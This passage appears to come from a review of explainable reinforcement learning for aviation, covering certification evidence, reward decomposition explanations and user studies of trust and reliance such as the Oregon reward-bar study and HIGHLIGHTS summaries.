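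A teaching case study, Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, describes how an agent's advice might reach a controller. The agent trains in simulation, and its policy stays fixed during the operational trial. In the trial, it uses live surveillance data to recommend a clearance, which is an instruction such as a change of course or altitude. The controller decides whether to issue it. The display can also show the agent's estimate of future reward as a signal of confidence. A controller could easily misread this number, because in heavy traffic it may be low even when the recommended clearance is the best one available. The controller might then reject good advice.

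### Seconds for a pilot, months for a certifier

An adaptive controller might be most useful in an emergency, when a pilot has the least time to read an explanation. According to industry figures cited by Lemos, accidents involving loss of control in flight caused 51% of aviation deaths from 2015 to 2019. These accidents often surprise the crew, and the automation may fall back on simpler modes or hand direct control to the pilots just as their workload rises. An RL controller that could keep flying a damaged aircraft would help, but if it suddenly pushes the nose down to escape a stall, the pilot may have only a few seconds to decide whether to let it continue.

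A chart of the agent's reasons would be a poor use of those seconds. The pilot might have time to glance at a single indication, such as "stall recovery", and would already need to know what that mode does. Much of the explaining therefore has to happen before the flight. In a simulator, pilots could watch the controller recover from several stalls and practise predicting its next command. EASA's questions for applicants cover training, but Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, describes using machine learning to adapt training to the data that trainees produce, which is different from teaching pilots how a learned controller behaves.

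Air traffic controllers often have more time than that, perhaps several minutes before two aircraft come too close. But they are watching other aircraft too, so reading a long explanation of one conflict could make them slower to notice the next. A short reason with more detail on request would suit them better than a full account every time.

A certifier can spend months on the evidence, ask for more tests and send the reinforcement-learning controller back to its designers. That leaves time to read a long technical explanation and compare it with thousands of simulated flights. A certifier who overlooks a fault may allow it onto every aircraft of that type, whereas a pilot who misreads a message may take over unnecessarily on one approach.

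At Level 3, EASA considers operations in which the end user is remote or absent, so no one would be in the cockpit to read an explanation displayed there. mefby describes one proposed solution, an independent oversight system that takes over the human's monitoring role. A certifier would also have to examine that system, which could not depend on explanations that only a pilot would understand.

### Does a certifier need an explanation or a proof?

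Certifiers of conventional software rely on traceability. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. They must also show that it stays safe when equipment fails or a sensor sends bad data. An engineer can point to the lines of code that stop a conventional autopilot from commanding too steep a climb, but can't do this for a trained neural network. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, attributes the shortcomings of existing software standards to the shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

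It might seem that enough test flights could settle the matter without an explanation. For large aircraft, the usual benchmark is that a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than $\lambda$, a tester needs enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%:

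$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Showing that a system fails at most once in a billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to fly that many. Simulators can accumulate hours much faster, but those hours count only if the simulator represents the real aircraft and the conditions it will meet. This is one reason aviation authorities judge software largely by how engineers developed and checked it.

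A mathematical proof could cover every state in a given range without flying through each one, but it has to prove the right property. The pitch controller with 21 elevator settings can never command more than 0.25 radians, because it has no larger setting. This bound needs no explanation, but it guarantees very little about safety, because a series of permitted commands can still stall the aircraft. A certifier would prefer a proof that the aircraft never stalls from any starting state in the approved range. Such a proof has to include a mathematical model of the aircraft, and it may not hold for a real aircraft with ice on its wings.

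Engineers can also put a limiter around the agent. This simple conventional program could monitor speed and attitude and take control if the aircraft came too close to a stall. The certifier could then examine the limiter line by line and would depend less on understanding the neural network. This seems the most promising way to certify an opaque controller, but the limiter must act early enough for recovery to be possible, and it protects only against the dangers its designers thought of. The pilot also has to understand the limiter, because the sharp nose-down command may now come from it instead of the agent.

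According to mefby, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system, and aims for uncertainty that applicants can bound and manage. The applicant declares the conditions in which the system should work and provides evidence that it works there. EASA requires more evidence when a failure could cause more harm. Proposed Issue 03 would let a system that clearly improves safety qualify for an assurance level one step lower, but never where the possible failures are the most catastrophic. A pitch controller that could cause a crash would therefore be unlikely to benefit.

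On this view, the certifier mainly needs evidence of bounded behaviour, and explanations help show where that evidence is weak. Suppose the pitch controller passes 10,000 simulated approaches, and a SHAP analysis then shows that its commands depend heavily on the outside air temperature. That may be harmless, since air density affects how an aircraft flies. But if nearly all the simulated approaches were in warm weather, the certifier has good reason to ask for tests in the cold, because the SHAP analysis can't show whether the controller is safe there.

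Explanations can also reveal that the applicant's requirements are incomplete. A proof that the controller stays within every written limit would not expose a missing requirement, such as one for staying on the approach path. An explanation of what the controller is optimizing for might reveal the gap to a reader who knows how to land an aircraft.

How far a certifier can rely on an explanation depends on its role in the safety argument. EASA says that an AI-based tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification (formal approval for that use) if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs in safety work without that check, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. The same reasoning should apply to a decision tree that imitates an opaque controller. A wrong tree does little harm if an engineer uses it to choose extra tests,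 but if a certifier approves the controller because the tree looks sensible, somebody has to show that the tree matches the controller near the stall.

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, are more optimistic about using explanations in certification. They argue that explanations can help people audit automated systems and hold someone accountable for them. But they also warn that explanations produced after the fact can create a false sense of understanding, and they want researchers to test them for faithfulness and stability. These tests are important for certifiers. For example, an explanation that changes completely after a tiny change in airspeed, while the elevator command stays the same, would be hard to use as evidence.

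A safety assurance argument can combine the different kinds of evidence by breaking a broad claim about safety into smaller claims and attaching evidence to each. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for machine learning, to build these arguments for RL. Its running example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting anything, a much easier problem than landing a jet. For the pitch controller, the smaller claims might be that the reward reflects the safety requirements, that the simulator matches the aircraft and that the limiter acts in time. An explanation of the agent's preferences could support the claim about the reward, but not the claim about the simulator, which engineers would have to check against measurements from real flights.

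## What can a user learn from splitting the agent's reward into parts?

Designers usually build a reward by adding several terms. A pitch controller's reward might combine penalties for missing the desired angle, for a rough ride and for flying too low. An ordinary agent learns only from the total, so its Q-values show that it rates one elevator command above another but not why. Reward decomposition keeps the terms separate during learning. The agent still chooses by the total, but a user can see how much each term contributed to that total.

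Researchers first split rewards to make agents learn faster. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues showed that some of the older learning methods give misleading explanations, and developed a method that doesn't.

### One set of Q-values for each reward type

Let $C$ be the set of reward types, such as tracking, comfort and altitude. The agent learns a separate Q-function, $Q_c$, for each type $c$, which counts only future rewards of that type. Rewards and Q-values both add up:

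$$r(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}r_c(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)=\sum_{c\in C}Q_c(s,a)$$

The agent adds up each action's Q-values across the reward types and takes the action with the highest sum. For a small problem, the agent needs one table of Q-values per type. For a larger one, each type can have its own neural network, or the types can share a network's early layers and have separate outputs.

The difficulty lies in the learning rule. Q-learning updates each estimate using the best next action, but the best action for comfort may be a poor one for tracking. Juozapaitis and colleagues find the action $a^{+}$ that is best overall in the next state and use it to update every type:

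$$a^{+}=\arg\max_{a'}\sum_{c\in C}Q_c(s',a')$$

$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow Q_c(s,a)+\alpha\left(r_c+\gamma\,Q_c(s',a^{+})-Q_c(s,a)\right)$$

The comfort values then predict how comfortable the agent's actual flight will be. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the values for each type converge to the correct ones if they are stored in tables and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks.

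An older method, the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), calculates the value of each reward type as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that type. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood on the square below a treasure and kept walking into a wall instead of stepping up to collect it. HRA calculated the treasure values as if the agent would take the treasure later, and the gold values as if it would go for some gold first. Taking the treasure would end the game before the agent could collect any gold, so walking into the wall always had the higher total value.

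Another method, decomposed SARSA, calculates its values from the action the agent takes next in training, including random actions taken to explore. The values therefore describe an agent that still makes random moves, although engineers normally switch these off once training ends.

### From Q-values to reasons

Suppose a controller is lowering the nose towards a new target, and the passengers already feel light in their seats. Action A holds the elevator still, and action B lowers the nose faster. With invented numbers, the Q-values might be:

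| Reward type | A: hold | B: lower faster | Difference, A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | −4.0 | −3.6 | −0.4 |
| Comfort | −0.5 | −1.4 | +0.9 |
| Altitude | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Total | −4.6 | −5.1 | +0.5 |

The last column, apart from the total, is a reward difference explanation (RDX). For each reward type, it gives $\Delta_c=Q_c(s,a_1)-Q_c(s,a_2)$, where $a_1$ is the chosen action and $a_2$ the alternative. Action A is worse for tracking but better for comfort, and the gain in comfort alone is enough to justify it. Tracking has the largest value for A, so a user who saw only A's values might wrongly conclude that the agent chose A because of tracking.

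An RDX becomes hard to read when there are many reward types. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward has more than ten. For such cases they propose the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), which keeps only the reasons needed to settle the comparison. It starts from $d$, the total disadvantage of the chosen action:

$$d=\sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0}|\Delta_c|$$

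The positive part, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of types whose combined advantage exceeds $d$:

$$\mathrm{MSX}^{+}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}\Delta_c>d$$

A program can find this set by adding the advantages from largest to smallest until their sum exceeds $d$. In the example, $d$ is 0.4 and comfort contributes 0.9, so MSX⁺ contains only comfort.

The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why every reason in MSX⁺ is necessary. The program removes the smallest reason from MSX⁺, adds up what remains to get $v$, and looks for the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds $v$:

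$$v=\sum_{c\in\mathrm{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c-\min_{c\in\mathrm{MSX}^{+}}\Delta_c$$

$$\mathrm{MSX}^{-}=\arg\min_{M\subseteq C}|M|\quad\text{such that}\quad\sum_{c\in M}-\Delta_c>v$$

In the example, nothing remains once comfort is removed, so $v$ is 0 and the tracking disadvantage of 0.4 exceeds it. The MSX therefore contains comfort (in favour) and tracking (against), and leaves out only altitude.

The MSX can leave out more reasons when there are more reward types. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an action gains 0.9 on comfort, 0.5 on fuel, 0.2 on speed and 0.1 on noise, but loses 1.0 on tracking and 0.1 on wear. Comfort alone does not outweigh the total loss of 1.1, but comfort and fuel together do. The MSX also includes tracking, because its loss of 1.0 outweighs the 0.9 gain on comfort and so shows why fuel is needed. It therefore contains three of the six reasons, with comfort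 and fuel in favour and tracking against.

Juozapaitis and colleagues aimed their case studies at RL experts, but one of their findings would also interest a certifier. They trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft, using a reward that included "shaping" terms, which are extra rewards that guide learning. Near the landing pad, they expected the crash penalty to matter most, but the shaping terms for speed and distance accounted for nearly all of the agent's preferences. The agent landed safely, so its behaviour alone would not have revealed this.

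They also found that the HRA agent had large positive Q-values for types that could only bring penalties. Any positive Q-value for such a type is wrong, and the researchers traced these to small errors from the training software that grew as the agent learned. Certifiers could run the same kind of check without knowing how the agent should fly.

### A simulated business jet

Lemos applied reward decomposition to a simulated Cessna Citation 500. The simulation left out sideways motion and wind, and its linear model of the aircraft is accurate only near steady flight at 2,000 metres and 90 metres per second. Twenty times a second, the agent could change the elevator angle by −0.1, 0 or +0.1 degrees, where a positive change lowers the nose.

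The agent had three reward types. The tracking penalty grew with the gap between the actual and desired pitch. The comfort penalty applied when the load factor, which passengers feel as heaviness or lightness, was outside the range 0.7 to 1.3 g. The altitude penalty applied below 1,900 metres. Learning was unstable in early tests, so Lemos multiplied all three rewards by ten whenever the aircraft was at or above 1,915 metres.

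At 2.5 seconds in the first test flight, the agent faced much the same choice as in the invented example. It was lowering the nose, and the load factor had already fallen to 0.7 g. The Q-values for the three commands looked so similar on a bar chart that Lemos could not see why the agent was holding the elevator still. The RDX showed that lowering the nose faster would have improved tracking but reduced comfort by more, while slowing the movement would have improved comfort but worsened tracking by more.

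Other explanations were less reassuring. At 4.2 seconds, the agent chose its command to improve tracking, but the altitude values slightly favoured pushing the nose down, towards the altitude limit. Lemos found that these counterintuitive values were common when the aircraft was well above the limit. He suggests that the agent had learned to avoid descending only when the limit was close. Discounting may also have contributed. With his discount factor of 0.99 and 20 steps a second, a penalty 20 seconds away counts for less than 2% of its full value, so the network's errors could easily exceed the value it is estimating. The altitude values rarely affected the agent's choice at those heights, but a pilot who saw them on a chart would not know to ignore them.

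At 12 seconds, the load factor was about 1 g, well within the comfortable range, yet the agent based its command on comfort and briefly drifted off the desired pitch. Lemos concluded that the agent had overestimated the comfort reward. Comfort was the agent's real reason, so a pilot could read the explanation correctly and still wrongly believe that the passengers' comfort was at risk. An ordinary agent, trained on the undivided reward, drifted in a similar way, but Lemos had no explanation to help work out why.

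Each RDX covers a single decision, so Lemos added the dominant reward explanation (DRX) to cover longer periods. At every step, DRX compares the chosen command with each alternative, finds the MSX⁺ and adds one to the count of each reward type in it. With three possible commands, it makes 40 comparisons per second of flight.

In the second test flight, following the desired pitch would have taken the aircraft below the 1,900-metre limit. The DRX showed that tracking justified most of the commands during the descent. The commands then traded off altitude against tracking as the agent raised the nose and levelled off just above the limit. The RDX located the turning point more precisely. At 18.6 seconds tracking still determined the command, but by 20.6 seconds altitude alone was enough to justify raising the nose. An accident investigator could use a DRX to find the period worth examining,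 then examine it with an RDX.

A DRX records how often a reward type justified a command, but not how strongly. If comfort decides a hundred commands by a small margin, it gets a hundred counts, while altitude may get only one for the command that prevents a crash. Near the end of the second flight, comfort had a high count even though the load factor was far from its limits. Lemos took this as a sign that the agent had not fully learned the task.

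Splitting the reward did not noticeably harm the controller's performance. Over 25 training runs each, the decomposed and ordinary agents ended with similar average rewards, but the decomposed agent took almost three times as long to train because it had three networks instead of one. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention that the networks could share their early layers, which might shorten training.

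No pilots tested the explanations. Lemos calls them straightforward and intuitive, but he is the engineer who designed the reward and already knew what each part meant. He recommends experiments with pilots as a next step.

### What students understood from reward bars

The best evidence on how laypeople use these explanations comes from a laboratory study with 124 participants at Oregon State University. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues first described it in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) and gave a fuller account in *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. Of the 124 participants, 97 had played strategy games for at least ten hours.

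The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which its tank had to attack one of four objects on a map. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which object it would attack and then saw its choice. One group also saw reward bars, which chart the Q-values for six reward types under each possible attack. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affected the agent's estimates. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

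At the end, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four ideas worth 25 points each: the agent acts consistently, maximises its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets. Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). The gap was about 23 points, judging from the published variance figures. When the groups were pooled, participants who saw reward bars also scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012), but half of those with bars also saw saliency maps, so the study is weaker evidence for reward bars alone than for the combination.

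The reward bars revealed a fault that was almost invisible in the agent's behaviour. Even the agent's values for attacking enemies included heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts, although the trained agent never seemed to attack a friend when it had another choice. It had learned with decomposed SARSA, so its values still accounted for the random attacks it had made in training. A certifier would want to know about such a fault, but only eight of the roughly 60 participants who saw the bars noticed this excessive caution, and none of the other participants did.

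Reward bars also seemed to help when an enemy tank was on the map. Many participants expected the agent to attack a tank that threatened a friendly city, but the agent attacked tanks only when there was no other enemy. The groups with reward bars made the best predictions in all three situations with a tank, although in one of them 77% of all participants were wrong. The six reward types covered forts, towns and cities but not enemy tanks, so the chart labels may have been a useful clue.

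Elsewhere, the explanations did not consistently improve predictions. At three decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some participants with both explanations tried to take everything into account, while those with neither applied a simple rule that happened to be right. No group's predictions improved over the session.

The explanations also took time and effort. Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. People with both explanations spent longer on each decision than you would expect from adding the time for the game to the time for each explanation. They ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups combined. This may be partly because they could look at four rows of saliency maps, while the saliency-only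 group had one. Participants had eight minutes for most decisions, far longer than a pilot would have during an approach.

People who saw only reward bars also referred less often to the current state of the game when explaining their predictions. Many tried to predict what the next chart would look like. If pilots did the same, they might watch the chart instead of the altimeter.

### Telling agents with different priorities apart

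In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022; final version 2023), Septon, Huber and colleagues asked whether reward bars help people work out an agent's main priorities. One study used four agents in a motorway driving simulation. Some of these, for example, received more reward for speeding up and others for keeping to the right-hand lane. Another study used three agents playing Ms. Pac-Man.

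Participants saw either moments that a program had selected as important or situations that the agent often met, with or without reward bars. The bars helped people identify the agents' priorities in both studies. Selecting important moments helped in Ms. Pac-Man, though less than the bars did. Combining the two improved understanding further when an agent's preferences differed only slightly.

The test suited reward bars unusually well because participants answered questions about priorities, which the bars show almost directly. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers had also used the agents' Q-values, together with their behaviour, to decide the right answers, so people who saw the bars were looking at some of the same information. The results are good evidence that people can read such a chart, but they don't show that a pilot could use one to decide when to take over.

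Both studies trained their agents with HRA, the method that led the grid-world agent into a wall. Septon and colleagues argue that reward decomposition represents the agent's decisions faithfully because the agent uses these values to choose. The values do explain the choice, but HRA values can be wrong about what will follow from it. For example, an HRA agent may change lanes because of a predicted speed reward that its later actions will never earn. Septon and colleagues checked that HRA did not make learning worse in the driving simulation, but this does not show that its predictions were accurate.

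Later work has often combined the bars with other explanations. Saulières lists several such projects, including one that adds descriptions of the agent's policy. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) is part of related research that shows users what would have happened if the agent had taken a different action. This could supply detail that the bars lack. A pilot can see from a comfort value of −1.4 that the agent expects discomfort, but not when it will come or what the aircraft will be doing.

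### How well it serves the five goals

Reward decomposition is best at showing what causes an agent's choice. When an agent chooses by adding up separate Q-values, an RDX shows the actual calculation behind its preference, whereas a surrogate model can only approximate it. But an RDX does not show which measurements led to those values. If the comfort values change sharply, the cause might be the aircraft's speed, its rate of rotation or a faulty sensor. Anderson and colleagues tried to fill this gap with saliency maps for individual bars.

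The evidence on trustworthiness so far is mostly about finding faults, such as the excessive caution in the strategy game, the shaping rewards in the landing task and the overestimated comfort reward in the Cessna. Finding such faults can prevent unwarranted trust in an agent. Lemos cites the Oregon study as showing that reward decomposition increases users' trust, but Anderson and colleagues measured understanding, predictions and workload in that study, not trust. They also tested plain reward bars, not the RDX that Lemos found much clearer.

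Reward decomposition contributes little to transferability. The agent produces a full set of Q-values for any state, even one unlike any in its training, and the chart doesn't show that those values are less reliable. A DRX is similarly limited because it describes only the flight it was calculated from. If the aircraft never approaches the altitude limit, the altitude count will probably stay low, and a certifier might wrongly conclude that the agent gives little weight to altitude.

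The method also gives users little information about confidence. A small difference between the values of two commands doesn't mean the agent is uncertain, since it may have estimated both very accurately, and a large difference can be badly wrong. Simple limits can catch some errors. Lemos's comfort penalty is at most 3 per step, so with his discount factor the correct comfort value must lie between −300 and 0. A value outside that range must be wrong, but a value inside it could still be far from correct.

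Splitting the reward only partly meets the need for interactivity. In Juozapaitis and colleagues' interface, a user can step through a recorded run, pick any two actions and see why the agent preferred one to the other. A pilot could use this in training to ask why the controller did not pull up earlier. The method offers no comparable way to correct the agent. Doubling the comfort values on the chart would change the next command, but the Q-values would still be based on the agent following its old policy afterwards. A lasting change would normally require more training.

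Milani and colleagues criticize reward-based explanations more generally. They accept that these explanations may help laypeople understand how objectives influence an agent, but argue that further steps are needed before people can act on them. An RDX can show a pilot that the controller is putting comfort ahead of tracking, but the pilot must still judge whether that is acceptable on this approach and how long it will last.

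### Rewards that don't divide neatly

Reward decomposition needs a reward that is a sum of parts that mean something to the user. Users can easily understand terms for tracking, comfort and altitude, but not a term that only keeps training stable. The designer also has to choose the parts before training begins, so a certifier who receives a finished agent can't simply ask for them.

A designer can leave an important part of the reward out of the explanation. Septon and colleagues explained their driving agents with a chart that had three bars, for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping right. The agents also received a penalty for crashing, but it had no bar, so a user could not have learned from the chart whether an agent had changed lanes to avoid a collision.

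Labels can mislead even when every part has one. Lemos's rewards were ten times larger at or above 1,915 metres, so the same tracking error was penalized ten times as heavily just above that height as just below it. A command to descend might therefore improve the tracking values partly because later errors would be penalized less, even if the aircraft tracked no better. The bar labelled "tracking" would then partly measure altitude, and a pilot would have to know about the multiplier to interpret it correctly.

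### Continuous control

In its original form, the method also needs a limited list of actions, because the agent has to compare the total Q-value of each one. Flight controls move continuously, so Lemos gave his agent only three elevator changes to choose from. At 0.1 degrees per step and 20 steps a second, the agent could not move the elevator faster than two degrees per second. That may be enough for gentle manoeuvres near steady flight, but it could be too slow to recover from a stall. A longer list would allow faster movements, but training would take longer.

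Many flight controllers that use RL avoid the problem with actor-critic algorithms. One network, the actor, chooses the command directly from a continuous range. Another, the critic, estimates how good the choice is and guides the actor's training. Lemos recommended developing a version of reward decomposition for these algorithms. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues have since shown how to build separate value estimates into a broad class of them (*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2022). Reward decomposition in general therefore no longer requires a list of discrete actions.

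This work was meant to help developers find out why an agent is learning badly, so it does not show whether pilots would benefit. The explanation is also less directly tied to the agent's choice. Lemos's agent picks a command by adding up the values on the chart, while an actor picks one without using the critic's values. If the actor has not fully learned what those values imply, the chart may give the highest total to a gentle elevator movement while the actor commands a sharp one.

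## Does an explanation lead users to trust the agent when they should?

A pilot who reads a reward chart correctly still has to decide whether to leave the controller in charge. That decision involves trust, reliance and trustworthiness, which papers on explanation often conflate. Trust is the pilot's attitude towards the controller. Reliance is the act of leaving it in charge, for example by letting a sharp nose-down command continue. The controller is trustworthy if it deserves to be left in charge in the present conditions. A tired pilot may rely on a controller without trusting it much, and a pilot who trusts it completely may still fly an approach by hand for practice.

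Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a drive in his father's new car, which recognised traffic signs and adjusted its speed to match. At one point it slowed far more than seemed necessary. Huber and his father couldn't tell whether the car had misread a sign, the cruise control had failed or they had missed a sign that the car had read correctly. For the rest of the drive, his father was ready to brake at any moment. Their trust and reliance fell at once, although the car may have been right.

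Huber takes his standard from Lee and See (2004), who call trust appropriate when it matches a system's true capabilities (also known as calibrated trust). By this standard, a good explanation of a bad controller should make the pilot trust the controller less.

### How an explanation can raise trust and worsen decisions

Suppose the pitch controller only gives advice, and a pilot accepts or rejects each of its 100 recommendations, 80 of which are correct. The table shows invented results for a pilot given no explanation, a fluent explanation that makes every recommendation sound sensible, and an explanation that exposes most of the errors.

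| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Informative explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 68 | 76 | 74 |
| Correct advice rejected | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Incorrect advice accepted | 4 | 18 | 2 |
| Incorrect advice rejected | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Total accepted | 72 | 94 | 76 |
| Right decisions | 84 | 78 | 92 |
| Trust rating out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 3.3 |

The persuasive explanation gets the highest trust rating and the highest acceptance, but the pilot makes six more wrong decisions than with no explanation. The mistakes are also more dangerous overall, because the pilot accepts bad advice in 18 cases, up from 4. Accepting bad advice may stall the aircraft, while rejecting good advice means some extra flying.

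The informative explanation mostly changes which recommendations the pilot accepts and hardly changes the trust rating. A researcher can see this only by knowing which advice was wrong and counting how often the pilot accepts correct advice and how often the pilot accepts wrong advice. If the agent never made a mistake during the experiment, the persuasive explanation would score best.

### An explanation for a fragile agent

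Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used an agent that people had good reason to be wary of. It played Amidar, an Atari game in which the player scores points by moving along lines on a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played well on the board it had trained on, but when the researchers removed a single enemy, which should make the game easier, it played significantly worse on average. It got worse still as they removed more. It seemed to be using the enemies' positions to decide how to move. Someone watching an ordinary game could easily credit the agent with a strategy it didn't have, such as "hiding" until an enemy had passed.

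The explanation that Druce and colleagues built has three parts. One is a graph that plots two quantities as the game goes on. The value estimate error is the gap between the reward the agent expects and the reward it goes on to collect:

$$\mathrm{VEE}=\sum_{t=N}^{\infty}\left|Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\right|$$

Here $N$ is the present step and $V$ is the discounted reward that the agent actually receives from each step onwards. The other quantity is the distance between the present state and the most similar state in the agent's training data. The researchers measure this distance using the numbers in the neural network's second-to-last layer, so two screens count as similar if the network represents them similarly.

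The graph is informative because it shows both the error and how familiar the state is. A small error in a familiar state may only mean that the agent has been there many times before, but a small error far from anything in training suggests that it has learned something general. Calculating the error requires playing the game to the end, so a pilot could not have this graph during a flight, although Druce and colleagues suggest using the reward collected so far.

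The second part of the explanation describes the graph in words. The third shows "what if" scenarios. In each, the program changes the game slightly, for instance by moving the player or adding a line to the board, and lets the agent play on. A green border means the agent would still score more than 75% of its usual average, and a red border means it would score less.

Eighteen people took part in the experiment, some using this interface and others a plain one. They watched three agents in 12 video sequences each and filled in questionnaires. Then they looked at 36 still images from the game and predicted how well each agent would do.

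| Measure | Plain interface | With explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, out of 5 | 2.6 | 3.32 | Not significant (p = .058) |
| Acceptance, out of 5 | 2.67 | 4.02 | Significant (p = .03) |
| Correct predictions | | Slightly higher | No clear improvement |

The paper's abstract reports a statistically significant increase in both trust and acceptance, but the p-value for trust was .058, which is not significant at the conventional .05 level. That value appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test on the same figures would give about .12.

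The rise in acceptance is less impressive than it looks. All four acceptance questions were about the interface, such as whether it would be a useful aid in understanding how the player would perform in different game conditions. People with the plain interface had seen little more than a video of the game, so they had almost nothing to rate. People with the explanation had also received about 15 minutes of training in how to read it, compared with less than five for the others.

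The questionnaires in this experiment could not have detected misplaced trust. They contained only positive statements, such as "I can trust the Automated Game Player UI", and Druce and colleagues treated a higher score as a better result. A participant who understood the red borders perfectly might have rated a fragile agent as unreliable, and that low score would have counted against the explanation. One statement was about whether participants could judge when to trust the agent, but people who judge this wrongly can also agree with it. Participants also never had to choose between letting the agent play and taking over.

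The prediction task was a better test, because someone who can tell where an agent will do badly knows where not to rely on it. The explanation helped least on this task. Druce and colleagues acknowledge that users may not have gained a significantly better mental model. But with 18 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

*Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an experiment that came closer to measuring reliance. Participants saw critical moments from two agents playing Pong, one of which had trained for much longer. The researchers asked whether participants trusted each agent and whether they would take control from it in particular states. Because one agent was strong and the other weak, the experiment could reveal whether participants mistakenly placed high trust in both.

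### Selected moments of behaviour

Users rarely have time to watch an agent through enough whole games or flights to see what it does, so a policy summary shows them a small selection of moments instead. In *HIGHLIGHTS* (2018), Amir and Amir proposed a widely used way to select these moments. They hoped such summaries would help people choose between agents and learn the agents' capabilities and limitations.

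HIGHLIGHTS looks for states in which the choice of action matters a great deal. It calculates the importance of a state $s$ from the agent's own Q-values:

$$I(s)=\max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)-\min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Suppose the pitch controller can hold, raise or lower the nose. In level cruise, the Q-values for these actions might be −2.0, −2.1 and −2.3 (all numbers here are invented), so the importance is 0.3. On a slow approach close to the ground, raising the nose would stall the aircraft, so the Q-values might be −3, −80 and −12. The importance is 77, and the approach goes into the summary.

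The program runs the agent in simulation and calculates the importance of every state the agent encounters. It adds each new moment to the summary until the summary is full, then replaces the least important moment whenever a new one scores higher. In their original experiments, Amir and Amir used 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 steps each, including ten steps after the important state. A viewer who sees Pacman facing a ghost needs those later steps to see whether he escapes.

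A pilot would learn less from five near-stalls on similar approaches than from one near-stall and four other situations. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replaces it if the new state is more important. A less important state can then stay in the summary because no other state resembles it. *From Actions to Words* (2025) still used HIGHLIGHTS summaries as the baseline in its user study.

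Amir and Amir tested their HIGHLIGHTS summaries on three Pacman agents with different amounts of training. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips judged the agents' relative ability better than people who saw clips chosen in other ways.

A highlights reel can also mislead. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* notes that the clips show the agent's best performance, and its method adds other criteria for choosing moments. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in the most important states and so produce similar summaries, even if one is much better overall. It proposes choosing moments where the agents disagree.

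Relying on the agent's own Q-values is a more serious weakness for a certifier. If a controller has never learned that a certain combination of speed and pitch is dangerous, it will give similar Q-values to all its commands in that state. The state then scores low on importance, so the summary leaves out the moment that should reduce the certifier's trust. A summary also can't include a state that never came up in the simulations.

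### Huber's tests of trust and understanding

Huber ran three Pacman studies that combined HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries with explanations of single decisions. He trained agents with different rewards so that they would play differently. In the first study, a regular agent played for points, another got a reward only for eating power pills, and a third got an extra penalty when a ghost ate it.

To measure understanding, he asked participants to describe an agent's strategy and pick out the objects that mattered most to it. To measure appropriate trust, he showed them two agents at a time and asked which they would choose to play on their behalf. Participants earned a small bonus for choosing the agent with the higher average score. This tests reliance as much as trust, since participants had to act on their opinion.

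The first study had 133 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Some saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries and others saw clips of states the agent often encountered. Half of each group also saw saliency maps, drawn in green over the video.

| Average result | Frequent states | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices of agent, out of 3 | 1.63 | 2.1 |
| Understanding score | 1.5 | 2.5 |
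| Satisfaction in the understanding task, out of 5 | 3.17 | 3.63 |

These figures are for the groups without saliency maps, and all three differences are statistically significant. Guessing would give an average of 1.5 correct choices, so people who watched clips of frequent states learned almost nothing about which agent was better.

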